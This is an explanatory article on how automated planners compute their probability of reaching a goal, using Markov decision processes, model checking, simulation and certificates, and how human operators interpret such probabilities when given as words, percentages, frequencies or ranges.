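# How automated planners tell human operators their probability of reaching a goal

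## What it means for a planner to have a probability of reaching its goal

An automated planner is a program that chooses actions to bring about a goal, using a model of the world or the experience of earlier attempts. Outside toy problems its actions rarely have certain results: wheels slip, people stand in corridors, sensors misread. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe planners of this sort at work in mobile robots in offices and care homes, and in underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. Behind such a machine there is usually a person, the operator, who decides whether to send it out, how far to rely on it and when to take over. (Planning researchers also use "operator" for an action the machine can take, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

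A planner's goal probability is the probability, under a model that somebody built or fitted, that a goal event occurs if the planner follows its policy from the present state. The policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the planner may meet, and the goal event is a precisely stated outcome, such as "the parcel reaches the ward within ten minutes". When a planner reports "I will deliver the parcel, with probability 0.94", most operators will probably hear a forecast about the actual building and parcel, which is a broader claim than the one the planner has computed.

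*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) defines the value of a plan as its probability of reaching a goal state. This probability is a property of the plan, so different plans for the same problem can have different probabilities, as in the paper's sand castle example. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375, which is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4. A plan that checks for a moat after each dig, and builds once there is one or after three digs, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs less on average. A plan that repeats until the castle is built succeeds with probability 1.

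### From a model and a policy to a number

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Its running example is a robot on a grid of six cells. If the robot chooses "east" in one of the cells, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

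An MDP on its own has no probability of success. It leaves open which action comes next, and until something settles that there is nothing to take the probability of. A policy $\pi$ settles it. Once the action in every state is fixed, each state has a single distribution over next states, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process with chance in it but no choice. If the policy itself rolls dice, the chain averages over its choices, as in the definition that Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, gives:

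$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(s)(a)\, P(s,a,s')$$

Write $p(s)$ for the probability of ever reaching the goal from state $s$ of this chain. For a policy that picks one action per state, three lines determine it:

$$p(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a dead end} \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\; p(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A dead end is a state, other than the goal, that the planner can never leave. In the third line, the chance of reaching the goal from the current state is the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is to come next.

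The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the policy makes the robot move back and forth forever between the lift lobby and the stairwell next to it. Neither place is a dead end in the sense above, because the robot does leave it. The equations require only that the two places have the same $p$, so 0, 0.7 and 1 all fit. The true probability is 0, because the robot never makes its delivery. In general, the goal probability is the smallest solution. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, call the other solutions spurious. These matter again below, because a careless check can accept one.

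A time limit changes the calculation slightly. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the goal from $s$ within $k$ steps. At the goal, $p_k(s) = 1$ for every $k$. At every other state, $p_0(s) = 0$ and $p_{k+1}(s)$ is the weighted average of $p_k(s')$ over the next states $s'$. As $k$ grows, $p_k(s)$ rises towards $p(s)$.

The probability above is for the policy in use. The maximum goal probability is the largest that any policy could achieve in the same MDP. Replacing the third line with the largest such average over all available actions gives this maximum, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses this form. The two probabilities are equal only when the planner follows an optimal policy. A planner that reports the maximum while following a worse policy overstates its chances, and an operator can't tell this from the figure "94%"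 alone.

Choosing the optimal action in nearly every state is evidence about a policy, but it does not determine the policy's probability of reaching the goal, which depends on the states where it chooses differently. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, then used a program called Storm to compute each network's probability of meeting a requirement. In one run, a repair step made a network choose the optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a dataset but also made it violate the safety requirement. A further round of repair, which used the computed probability as feedback, made the network meet the requirement again.

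Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability that a stated property holds in a formal model. PRISM is another, and its query notation requires users to state the event whose probability they want.

- `Pmax=? [ F goal ]` asks for the largest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a state labelled "goal". The F stands for "at some point in the future".
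- `Pmax=? [ F<=10 goal ]` asks the same with a limit of ten steps.
- `Pmax=? [ !hazard U goal ]` asks for the largest probability of reaching the goal without entering a hazard on the way. The U stands for "until".
- `P>=0.8 [ F<=10 goal ]` has a yes-or-no answer. On an MDP it holds only if every policy reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8.

Once the policy is fixed, the resulting Markov chain has no choices left to maximise over, so the query omits "max". Gross gives the example of a policy that eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.82, which meets a requirement of at least 0.8 but not one of at least 0.9.

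### Two routes for one parcel

A robot at a depot has to deliver a parcel to a hospital ward. The short route goes through an awkward door. On each attempt, the robot gets through and delivers the parcel with probability 0.80, backs out and returns to the depot with probability 0.15, and gets stuck permanently with probability 0.05. The long route avoids the door. On that route, the robot delivers the parcel with probability 0.90 and gets stranded with probability 0.10.

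Under the policy "always take the short route", the goal probability $p$ at the depot satisfies

$$p = 0.80 \times 1 + 0.15 \times p + 0.05 \times 0,$$

so $0.85\,p = 0.80$ and $p = 0.941$. The long route gives 0.90. If the goal event is "the parcel gets there eventually", the short route is better, and `Pmax=? [ F goal ]` returns 0.941.

If the operator has time for only one attempt, the short route's probability of success is 0.80 and the long route's is still 0.90, so the long route is better. With two attempts, the short route is better again, at 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.92. So if a planner reports the 94% probability of eventually reaching the goal to an operator who wants the probability for this trip, its arithmetic is correct, but the figure is 14 percentage points too high and the planner recommends the wrong corridor.

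The model can also be wrong. Suppose getting stuck and backing out each really have probability 0.10. The chance of getting through at the first attempt is still 0.80, so a quick test of the door would not reveal the error. But the short route's probability of success is now 0.80/0.90 = 0.889, so the long route is again more likely to reach the goal.

Some tools can show how much this kind of error could change a reported probability. Parametric model checking, which both overviews by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe, represents an uncertain probability as a variable and returns a formula for the probability of reaching the goal. If $r$ is the probability of backing out, the formula for the short route is $0.80/(1-r)$, which exceeds the long route's 0.90 only when $r$ is above 1/9, or about 0.111. An operator who knows this threshold can ask whoever measured the door whether $r$ is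 above it. A related approach gives each uncertain probability a range. If $r$ is between 0.10 and 0.15, the planner should report a probability between 0.889 and 0.941 for the short route, a range that includes the long route's 0.90.

To interpret "94%", the operator therefore needs to know the event it refers to, the time limit for that event, and the model used to calculate the probability.

### When the planner cannot see the state

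In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the robot can no longer observe its state directly. Several states may produce the same observation, so the planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the robot may be in. The goal probability is then an average over that belief.

Draper, Hanks and Weld (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, a paper that first appeared in 1994, work through a small case. A robot has to paint a widget and then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. There is a 0.3 chance that the widget is flawed, and at the start every flawed widget also has a visible blemish. The sensor reports "ok" for every unblemished widget and, wrongly, for 10% of blemished ones. After an "ok", Bayes' rule gives a belief in a flaw of

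$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 1.0 \times 0.7} = 0.041.$$

A plan that ships every widget without inspecting it succeeds with probability 0.7. According to Draper and colleagues, a plan that inspects first and acts on the result succeeds with probability 0.97, because it fails only when a flawed widget gets an "ok" (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

The reported probability for that second plan changes as the plan runs. It is 0.97 before the inspection and drops to 0.959 after an "ok". After a "bad" it rises to 1, because only a blemished widget can produce that reading and the robot will correctly reject it. These figures are consistent because they are conditioned on different information, so an operator who sees the probability fall after an apparently good reading is not seeing a planner error.

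The example also contains a small lesson about goal events. The stated goal includes painting, and the paint action in the same paper fails one time in twenty. With a single coat of paint the whole goal has probability 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The 0.97 is really the probability of sorting the widget correctly. (A footnote in the paper does mention that painting several times would improve the plan.)

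Partial observation makes it much harder to find the best policy and its probability of reaching the goal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a version of their grid in which two cells look alike to the robot. Any policy that reacts only to the current observation then has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy with memory can do so by going east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the right cell, and only then turning south. For goals without a time limit, whether any policy can reach the goal with more than a given probability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every POMDP. Tools such as PRISM instead return lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability, and refine them if the gap is too wide. The difficulty comes from searching over all policies. For a single policy with finite memory, each combination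 of world state and memory state can be treated as one state of an ordinary Markov chain, and the equations above give the goal probability as a single figure. Littman and colleagues evaluate their plans with a chain of this kind.

### Computing the number and sampling it

For a fully observable model, a program can calculate the probability of reaching the goal by solving the equations, or estimate it by running the policy many times in a simulator and counting how often it reaches the goal.

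The most common way to solve these equations is value iteration, which starts with 0 everywhere except at the goal and applies them repeatedly. For the short route, it gives 0.80, 0.92, 0.938 and 0.9407, the probabilities of delivery within one, two, three and four attempts. These figures approach 0.941 from below without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for stopping. The usual rule is to stop when the figures barely change, but this can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a robot might get through a door with probability 0.0005 per attempt, get stuck in it with probability 0.0005, and otherwise back away and try again. Its true goal probability is 0.5, but the first round of value iteration gives 0.0005. Because that is a change of less than 0.001, a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop and report 0.0005.

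How often does this happen with real models? *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) cites evidence that the problem affects practical benchmarks and not just contrived ones. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) adds a counterweight: in most case studies to that date, plain value iteration had in fact come within its stated error. The remedy is cheap in any case. A second iteration starts from 1 instead of 0 and comes down from above, and the truth lies between the two. For the short route, four rounds give a lower figure of 0.9407 and an upper one of 0.9412. (Models with loops like the lobby and the stairwell need some preparation first, or the upper figure gets stuck.)

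The size of the model is the harder limit. In *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026) use the motivating example of a robot in a warehouse with 36 grid positions. Each state also records which aisles are blocked, so twenty aisles that can each be open or blocked would turn 36 positions into about 38 million states. They cite recent benchmarks in which PRISM and Storm still time out on large instances. Their own method, which concentrates effort on the parts of the model where values differ most, ran up to twice as fast as PRISM on models of up to a million states. They also point out that moving a shelf may force engineers to verify the whole model again, so a probability that was exact last week may no longer be correct.

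Simulation estimates the probability without enumerating the state space. The model-checking literature calls this statistical model checking, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out the statistics. Each simulated run reaches the goal with unknown probability $p$, and the share of successes in $n$ runs estimates $p$ with standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.941$, the standard error is about 0.024 for 100 runs and 0.0024 for 10,000. A hundred runs are not enough to rank the two routes. If 94 of 100 succeed, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that Budde and colleagues recommend, runs from about 0.874 to 0.978, which includes 0.90.

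Budde and colleagues found that many tools compute confidence intervals with a normal approximation, which misses the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. The problem is worst near 0 and 1, where a good planner will operate. A robot with a true goal probability of 0.99 completes 100 simulated runs without a failure about 37% of the time. The textbook formula then gives an interval of zero width at exactly 1, which implies that success is certain. For the same runs, Clopper and Pearson's interval extends down to 0.964. Okamoto's bound is safe for every $p$ but uses more runs than necessary. It requires 4,612 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, regardless of the results.

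An operator who hears "94%" cannot tell whether the planner calculated the figure from its model or estimated it from simulated runs. The difference hardly matters with 10,000 runs, but it does with 100, because the sampling error is larger. Neither method corrects for errors in the model. If the model has the robot back out of a doorway more often than the real robot does, 10,000 simulated trips will still converge on the model's figure of 0.941 rather than the robot's actual chance of reaching its goal.

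### Three ways to check a report

Anyone with the model and the policy can recompute the probability, but the program they use can also be wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues say that errors can come from ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in the underlying libraries. They propose a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can verify.

For the short route, one can check a claimed bound by hand. Substituting 0.95 for $p$ in the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.9425. Because this is no larger than 0.95, a theorem about smallest solutions (due to Knaster and Tarski) guarantees that the true value is no larger than 0.95 either. For a lower bound, the result must be no smaller than the claimed value. A bound of 0.94 passes this test, since 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.94 = 0.941. But the second test also accepts spurious solutions, such as a claimed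 probability of 1 for the robot that shuttles between lobby and stairwell. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a lower bound to come with a distance to the goal for each state with a positive claim, as proof that a path to the goal exists. They wrote a checker for these certificates, proved it correct with a proof assistant, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

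*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the older "Farkas" certificates establish that the probability from the initial state meets one fixed bound, whereas the type just described bounds the probability from every state. Bounds for every state are more useful to an operator who may have to take over halfway through a mission.

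Another way to check the probability is to inspect a witness, the behaviour that produces it. The short route fails with probability 0.059, of which 0.05 comes from getting stuck on the first attempt and nearly all the rest from getting stuck after one or two retries. An operator can read this without any mathematics and can challenge it if they know something the model leaves out, such as that the caretaker now props the door open or that three retries would drain the battery. When the probability violates a set limit, the witness is called a counterexample, a set of paths whose combined probability is too high. A witness is less conclusive than a certificate, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that verifying a witness takes a program more computation.

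Both of these checks use only the planner's model. If the real door strands the robot 10% of the time, the certificate for "at least 0.94" is still correct for the modeled door, which differs from the real one. The remaining check, comparing past reports with what happened, is the only one that uses real outcomes. It is also the only one available when the planner has no explicit model to hand over, as with a policy trained by trial and error on a physical robot.

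Statisticians judge a set of past reports on two separate qualities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the missions that got 80%, about 80% should succeed. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the missions that succeed from those that fail. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the reports into bins of similar stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The Brier score mixes the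 two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Take 100 missions, 50 on clear floors, where 45 succeed, and 50 on cluttered floors, where 25 succeed, and three planners that report on them:

| Stated probability (clear / cluttered) | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
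|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The planner that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in deciding which missions to send. The planner that reports 1.00 and 0.60 is overconfident every time, yet its reports sort the missions as well as the best ones do, and an operator who had learnt to subtract ten points would lose nothing. Which of the two faults is worse depends on the decision. To choose between two missions, an operator needs discrimination. To decide whether one particular mission is safe enough to start, the level itself has to be right. (All of this concerns the numbers. What a person makes of "a 94% chance" on hearing it is a separate, empirical matter.)

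The weakness of checking by outcomes is that it takes so many of them. Suppose the planner reports 0.941 for the short route and the truth is 0.889, the case in which the long route is the better choice. How many missions would it take to find out? A one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the error, needs, by the usual normal approximation with $p_0 = 16/17$ and $p_1 = 8/9$,

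$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 155$$

missions, and an exact binomial test asks for somewhat more. Over 155 missions the operator would expect about 9 failures if the report is right and about 17 if it is wrong. At ten deliveries a week that is nearly four months on the same route, with the same door and the same policy, and with no software update in between. Pooling missions from different routes gets there faster, but the result then concerns the planner's reports in general. It could come out well while the figure for this one door stayed wrong.

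## How people understand a probability stated in words, percentages or frequencies

A planner that computes a 0.94 probability of reaching its goal can report it to an operator in words ("very likely"), as a percentage, as a frequency ("94 of 100 such missions"), as a range, or in words with a number beside them. Researchers on risk communication have tested all of these formats, mostly with statements about climate, health and security. *Probability Information in Risk Communication* (Visschers, Meertens and colleagues, 2009), a review, describes the recommendations from this research as scattered over many publications, fields and formats. The experiments described below tested members of the public, students, hill-goers and some professional avalanche forecasters, but no operators of automated systems, so applying the results to operators is an inference.

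### What readers take "likely" to mean

Different groups of readers give fairly similar average values to most probability words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports a mean of 0.72 for "likely" from a 1967 experiment. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found a mean of 69% for the same word among 149 people in Britain. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement between populations on most of them, with "possible" as the notable exception.

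Individual readers differ widely in the probability they assign to the same phrase. In Bodenberger and Thommes's sample, interpretations of "likely" ranged from 25% to 100%, and those of "virtually certain" from 20% to 100%. A planner usually reports to one person, so this spread matters more than the average interpretation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, tries to reduce the spread in readers' interpretations by defining its terms. On its scale, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group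 saw the sentences alone, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range inside the official one.

When the sentences had no numbers in them, 53% of the best guesses fell outside the official range. With numbers, 41% still did. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The errors ran towards the middle of the scale: without numbers in the sentence, the median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 33% for "very unlikely". (The 33% may owe something to the material, because three of the six sentences with a low-probability term contain a double negative. Budescu and colleagues, however, report no systematic differences between sentences that shared a term.)

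Where the numbers appear also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, which use a verbal scale with an official range for each term. Some readers saw the term alone, some saw its range in brackets, and others could click through to a table or move the mouse over the term to see the range. The score was the overlap between the range a reader had in mind and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 10/19, or 53%. The average score was 66% with brackets and 32% with the term alone, and neither the table nor the mouse-over text helped much. Wintle and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Budescu's group in which participants opened the table only one time in eight. A glossary in a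 planner's manual would probably help no more than the table did.

The ranges in the IPCC's scale overlap, which can mislead operators. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", a term that starts at 90%. A planner with a goal probability of 0.94 could correctly report "likely", and an operator could reasonably conclude that the probability was below 90%.

People can also misread scales made of levels. European avalanche services publish a danger level from 1 to 5, and they intend the danger to rise roughly exponentially from one level to the next. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked users of the Scottish forecasts how likely a person crossing a large steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The median answers were 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100,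 which is close to a straight line, and only about 11% of respondents gave a pattern that steepened at every step. Professional forecasters didn't read the scale as intended either. The designer of a verbal scale for a robot's self-confidence should therefore expect operators to assume equal steps unless the display gives the numbers, and shouldn't count on experience to correct this.

### Giving words, wanting numbers

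People have reasons to state probabilities in words even though words are unreliable. Bodenberger and Thommes summarise earlier research in which speakers preferred to give probabilities in words while listeners preferred to receive numbers. Vague wording helps forecasters keep their credibility after a wrong forecast, and listeners value precision. Wintle and colleagues mention a better reason for using words, to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports.

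Avoiding blame is a poor reason to have a planner report probabilities in words, because nobody can check the calibration of a planner that only reports "likely" unless its designer has defined which probabilities the word covers. Concern about false precision is a better reason, since a computed 0.94 may be based on poor measurements of a door. But replacing the number with a word hides it without telling the operator that the measurements were poor.

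Words may also change decisions even when readers translate them correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 people a series of lottery tickets, each worth 200 pence or nothing. They described the chance of winning to 51 people in numbers and to 149 in IPCC terms, then asked for the lowest price each person would accept for each ticket. A random offer determined whether the ticket sold, so people did best by stating their true price. People who took "likely" to mean roughly 75% set prices about 23 pence lower than people who saw "75%", for a ticket with an expected value of 150 pence. The gap was about 14 pence between "about as likely as not" and "50%", and 6 pence between "virtually certain" and "99%", though the 6 pence gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

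The proposed explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. Someone who translates "likely" as 75% still doesn't know whether the speaker meant 75%. This seems plausible, but it rests on one online experiment with small stakes and only 51 people in the numerical group. A planner's 94% also falls between the probability at which the effect was largest and the one at which there was no clear effect.

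### Severity, direction and framing

People interpret a probability term differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common and, among equally common events, when its consequences were more severe. So "a failed delivery is unlikely" might convey a higher probability if the parcel contains blood for a transfusion than if it contains office post, even though the planner computed the same probability for both. This also makes it harder to choose a term. A 10% chance would normally count as "unlikely", but Ebert and colleagues warn that using that word for a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche could be misleading, or even irresponsible.

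Two terms can also convey nearly the same number but direct attention to opposite outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with "a small possibility" among 481 UK residents. On average, participants took the terms to mean 24% and 19%. When asked to pick a reason to complete the sentence, 97% of those given "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those given "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability", although the risk was the same. An operator might likewise prepare less for a failure that is "unlikely" than for one with "a small chance" of happening. However, in another experiment by Juanchich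 and colleagues, with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how concerned readers felt.

In attribute framing, logically equivalent descriptions, such as a 94% chance of success and a 6% chance of failure, lead to different decisions. The failure frame makes some comparisons easier to see. An improvement from 94% to 97% success looks modest, but it halves the failure rate from 6% to 3%. Over ten independent missions, each with a 94% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure is about 46%, since $1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$.

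Stating the probability of failure can also mislead when the goal has a deadline. If the goal is to deliver a parcel within ten minutes, failure includes arriving in the eleventh minute as well as getting stuck in a doorway. In three quarters of failed attempts at the short route, the robot ends up back at the depot and can try again, and it needs a rescue only in the rest.

### Percentages, frequencies and "94 of what?"

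A frequency such as "94 of 100 such missions" is the same number as 94%. It is simpler than what researchers strictly call natural frequencies, which carry a count through several steps, as in the widget inspection from the previous section. Of 1,000 widgets, 300 are flawed. The sensor passes 30 of these and all 700 sound ones, so 30 of the 730 widgets that pass, or 4.1%, are flawed. Bayes' rule gives the same result, but most people can follow these counts without the formula.

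The evidence on plain frequencies is mixed. In *Formats for improving risk communication in medical tradeoff decisions*, Waters, Weinstein and colleagues (2006) asked 2,601 people online whether a hypothetical treatment that lowered one risk and raised another would raise or lower the total risk. Participants were more accurate with percentages than with frequencies out of 100, and more accurate with a graph than with text alone. Ebert and colleagues cite research in which lay people expressed their own beliefs better as frequencies. In their avalanche survey, respondents' answers differed between percentages and frequencies at the lowest danger level and for the words "possible", "likely" and "very likely". These differences show that the format affects the answer, but not which format is more accurate. An operator who has to compare two routes or add up several risks faces a task closer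 to the one Waters and colleagues set, so there is some reason to prefer percentages for that operator.

A frequency has the advantage of raising the question of what the 100 cases are. Statisticians call these cases the reference class. For a computed goal probability, they are imagined runs of the planner's model, but an operator could easily mistake them for the robot's last 100 missions and read the report as a track record. Even a true track record can mislead. The robot in the earlier calibration example does succeed in 70 of 100 missions, but it succeeds in only half of those across a cluttered floor, so the overall figure is a bad guide for an operator about to send it across one.

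Stating what the denominator counts may not be enough to make people take it into account. Ebert and colleagues asked some respondents about 100 slopes and others about 100 days, and found no significant difference between their answers. The official avalanche danger level describes a region of at least 50 to 100 square kilometres, but a skier wants to know about one slope.

A vague goal event can also make a probability word harder to interpret. Budescu and colleagues noticed that readers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. They suspect that the vagueness of the first event caused the difference, but note that the two sentences differ in other ways. They advise authors to define events as precisely as possible. A planner can easily do this, because its query already contains the event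 and the time limit.

### Ranges and trust

A range can show the operator how uncertain the planner's estimate is, but designers may hesitate to include one for fear of losing the operator's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, either alone, with a minimum and maximum, or with a remark that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the numerical range and 3.5 with the remark.

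Across the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal remark lowered it by 0.55. In the fifth, on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on the trust of 1,531 readers. All these ranges were around facts about the present or recent past. The experiments didn't test a range around the probability of a future event, which is harder to grasp. A loss of trust is not always bad, because operators should rely less on a planner's figure if it is unreliable.

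It is less clear whether readers take in the width of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change detectably. Volunteers in the IPCC experiment did respond to width: the span of values they thought "very likely" could mean was 11 percentage points with the narrow ranges and 23 with the official ones. But they were interpreting a phrase with the range printed beside it, which is easier than judging how far to rely on a number.

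### One statement in six wordings

Suppose a planner whose goal is to deliver a parcel reports that "the policy reaches the goal within ten minutes with probability 0.94". The figure comes from 100 simulated runs and has the 95% interval given earlier, about 87% to 98%.

| Wording | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot will very likely deliver the parcel within ten minutes." | The event and the deadline | The number: some readers will hear less than 70%, and 91% and 98% get the same word |
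| "There is a 94% chance that the robot will deliver the parcel within ten minutes." | The number, in a form that is easy to compare with another route | The source of the number and its sampling error |
| "In 94 of 100 such missions, the robot delivers the parcel within ten minutes." | The number, and a reminder that there is a reference class | The meaning of "such": the sentence can pass for a track record |
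| "There is a 6% chance that the parcel will not arrive within ten minutes." | The number, with attention on what might need a backup | The difference between a late robot and a stranded one |
| "The chance of delivery within ten minutes is between 87% and 98%." | The sampling error | The best estimate, and any error in the model |
| "Delivery within ten minutes is very likely (94%)." | The number, and a quick gist for a reader who skims | The same as the plain percentage |

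All six versions leave out the policy and the starting state, so an operator can't tell that the figure no longer applies if someone takes over the controls or changes the plan. A fuller version would be: "In simulation, if the robot follows its current plan from here, about 94 runs in 100 deliver the parcel within ten minutes, and about 6 do not." That is a lot to read for someone watching several robots at once.

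## Template explanations for planners that give advice

The six wordings above all start from a goal probability. The planners in this section recommend university courses, prompt people who are washing their hands, or choose a robot's route. They explain each choice by filling in the blanks in a fixed sentence, or template. The number they fill in often looks like a goal probability but usually isn't one.

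### From "73.51%" to "0.86 times"

The earliest of these systems reported a probability. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2008) describes a planner that recommends pairs of elective courses to computer science students, who have three terms to pass six electives covering three subject areas. Its explanations refer to a scenario, which is a partial description of the state, such as "six courses completed, all areas covered". For a student with no electives yet, one explanation gave the recommended pair a 73.51% probability of leading to that scenario, the highest of any pair. This is the student's probability of reaching the goal if they take the recommended pair now and follow the planner's advice afterwards.

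Too many such sentences were true. Once the designers added their own list of desirable scenarios, the program could fill more than 450 templates for that one student, but it could not determine which combination of them justified the recommendation.

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) solved this by changing the quantity in the blank. Its basic template is "[action] is likely to take you to [scenario] about [number] times". In one explanation, the action is `TakeCS343&CS448`, the scenario is "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final", and the number is 0.86. The program then adds a comparison, in this case "which is as high as any other action".

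The number is an occupancy frequency, the expected number of times the policy visits the scenario. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_0$, the frequencies satisfy

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma \sum_s P(s,\pi(s),s')\,\lambda(s),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less, and $\gamma = 1$ means no discounting. The frequency of a scenario is the sum over the states that fit it.

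The parcel robot shows how an expected number of visits differs from a probability. On the short route, each attempt sends the robot back to the depot with probability 0.15, so without discounting the expected number of visits to the depot is $\lambda = 1 + 0.15\,\lambda$, or about 1.18, which is too large to be a probability. If the run ends on delivery, the expected number of visits to the ward is 0.80 × 1.18, or 0.941, which equals the goal probability. But if the robot waits at the ward and the model counts every step there, the expected count over three steps is 0.80 + 0.92 + 0.938, or about 2.66.

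Without discounting, a scenario's frequency is the probability of reaching it multiplied by the average number of visits in the runs that reach it. The frequency equals the probability when no run can visit the scenario twice. Otherwise, a frequency of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of one visit or a 40% chance of two, and the difference matters a great deal to an operator who needs the scenario to happen once.

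Discounting lowers the figure instead. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a run that ends on delivery, the frequency for the ward falls from 0.941 to 0.832. Khan and colleagues suggest reading the discount as a chance that the process stops at each step, here 10%. The 0.832 is then the probability of delivering before the process stops. That would be useful if the battery failed at that rate, but designers often choose a discount to make the computation converge.

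The 0.86 in the course example should be an actual probability, because a student reaches the final term only once and the model has no discount. The hand-washing example is harder to interpret. Its planner decides when to prompt a person with dementia, and Khan and colleagues adapted it from a POMDP by assuming that the state is fully observable. The explanation is for a nurse or carer who wants to check that the planner is working properly. It justifies giving no prompt in two sentences, one giving a frequency of about 0.71 for the hands being washed, clean and dry, and the other a frequency of about 12.71 for being in a state without a prompt.

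The 0.71 includes a discount of 0.95 per step, but a carer would probably read it as a 71% chance of success. If the scenario occurs only once, 0.71 fits both a 71% chance of immediate success and certain success after six or seven steps ($0.95^6$ is 0.735 and $0.95^7$ is 0.698). The carer couldn't mistake 12.71 for a probability, but would have to know that the maximum over 100 steps at this discount is about 19.9 to judge whether it is high.

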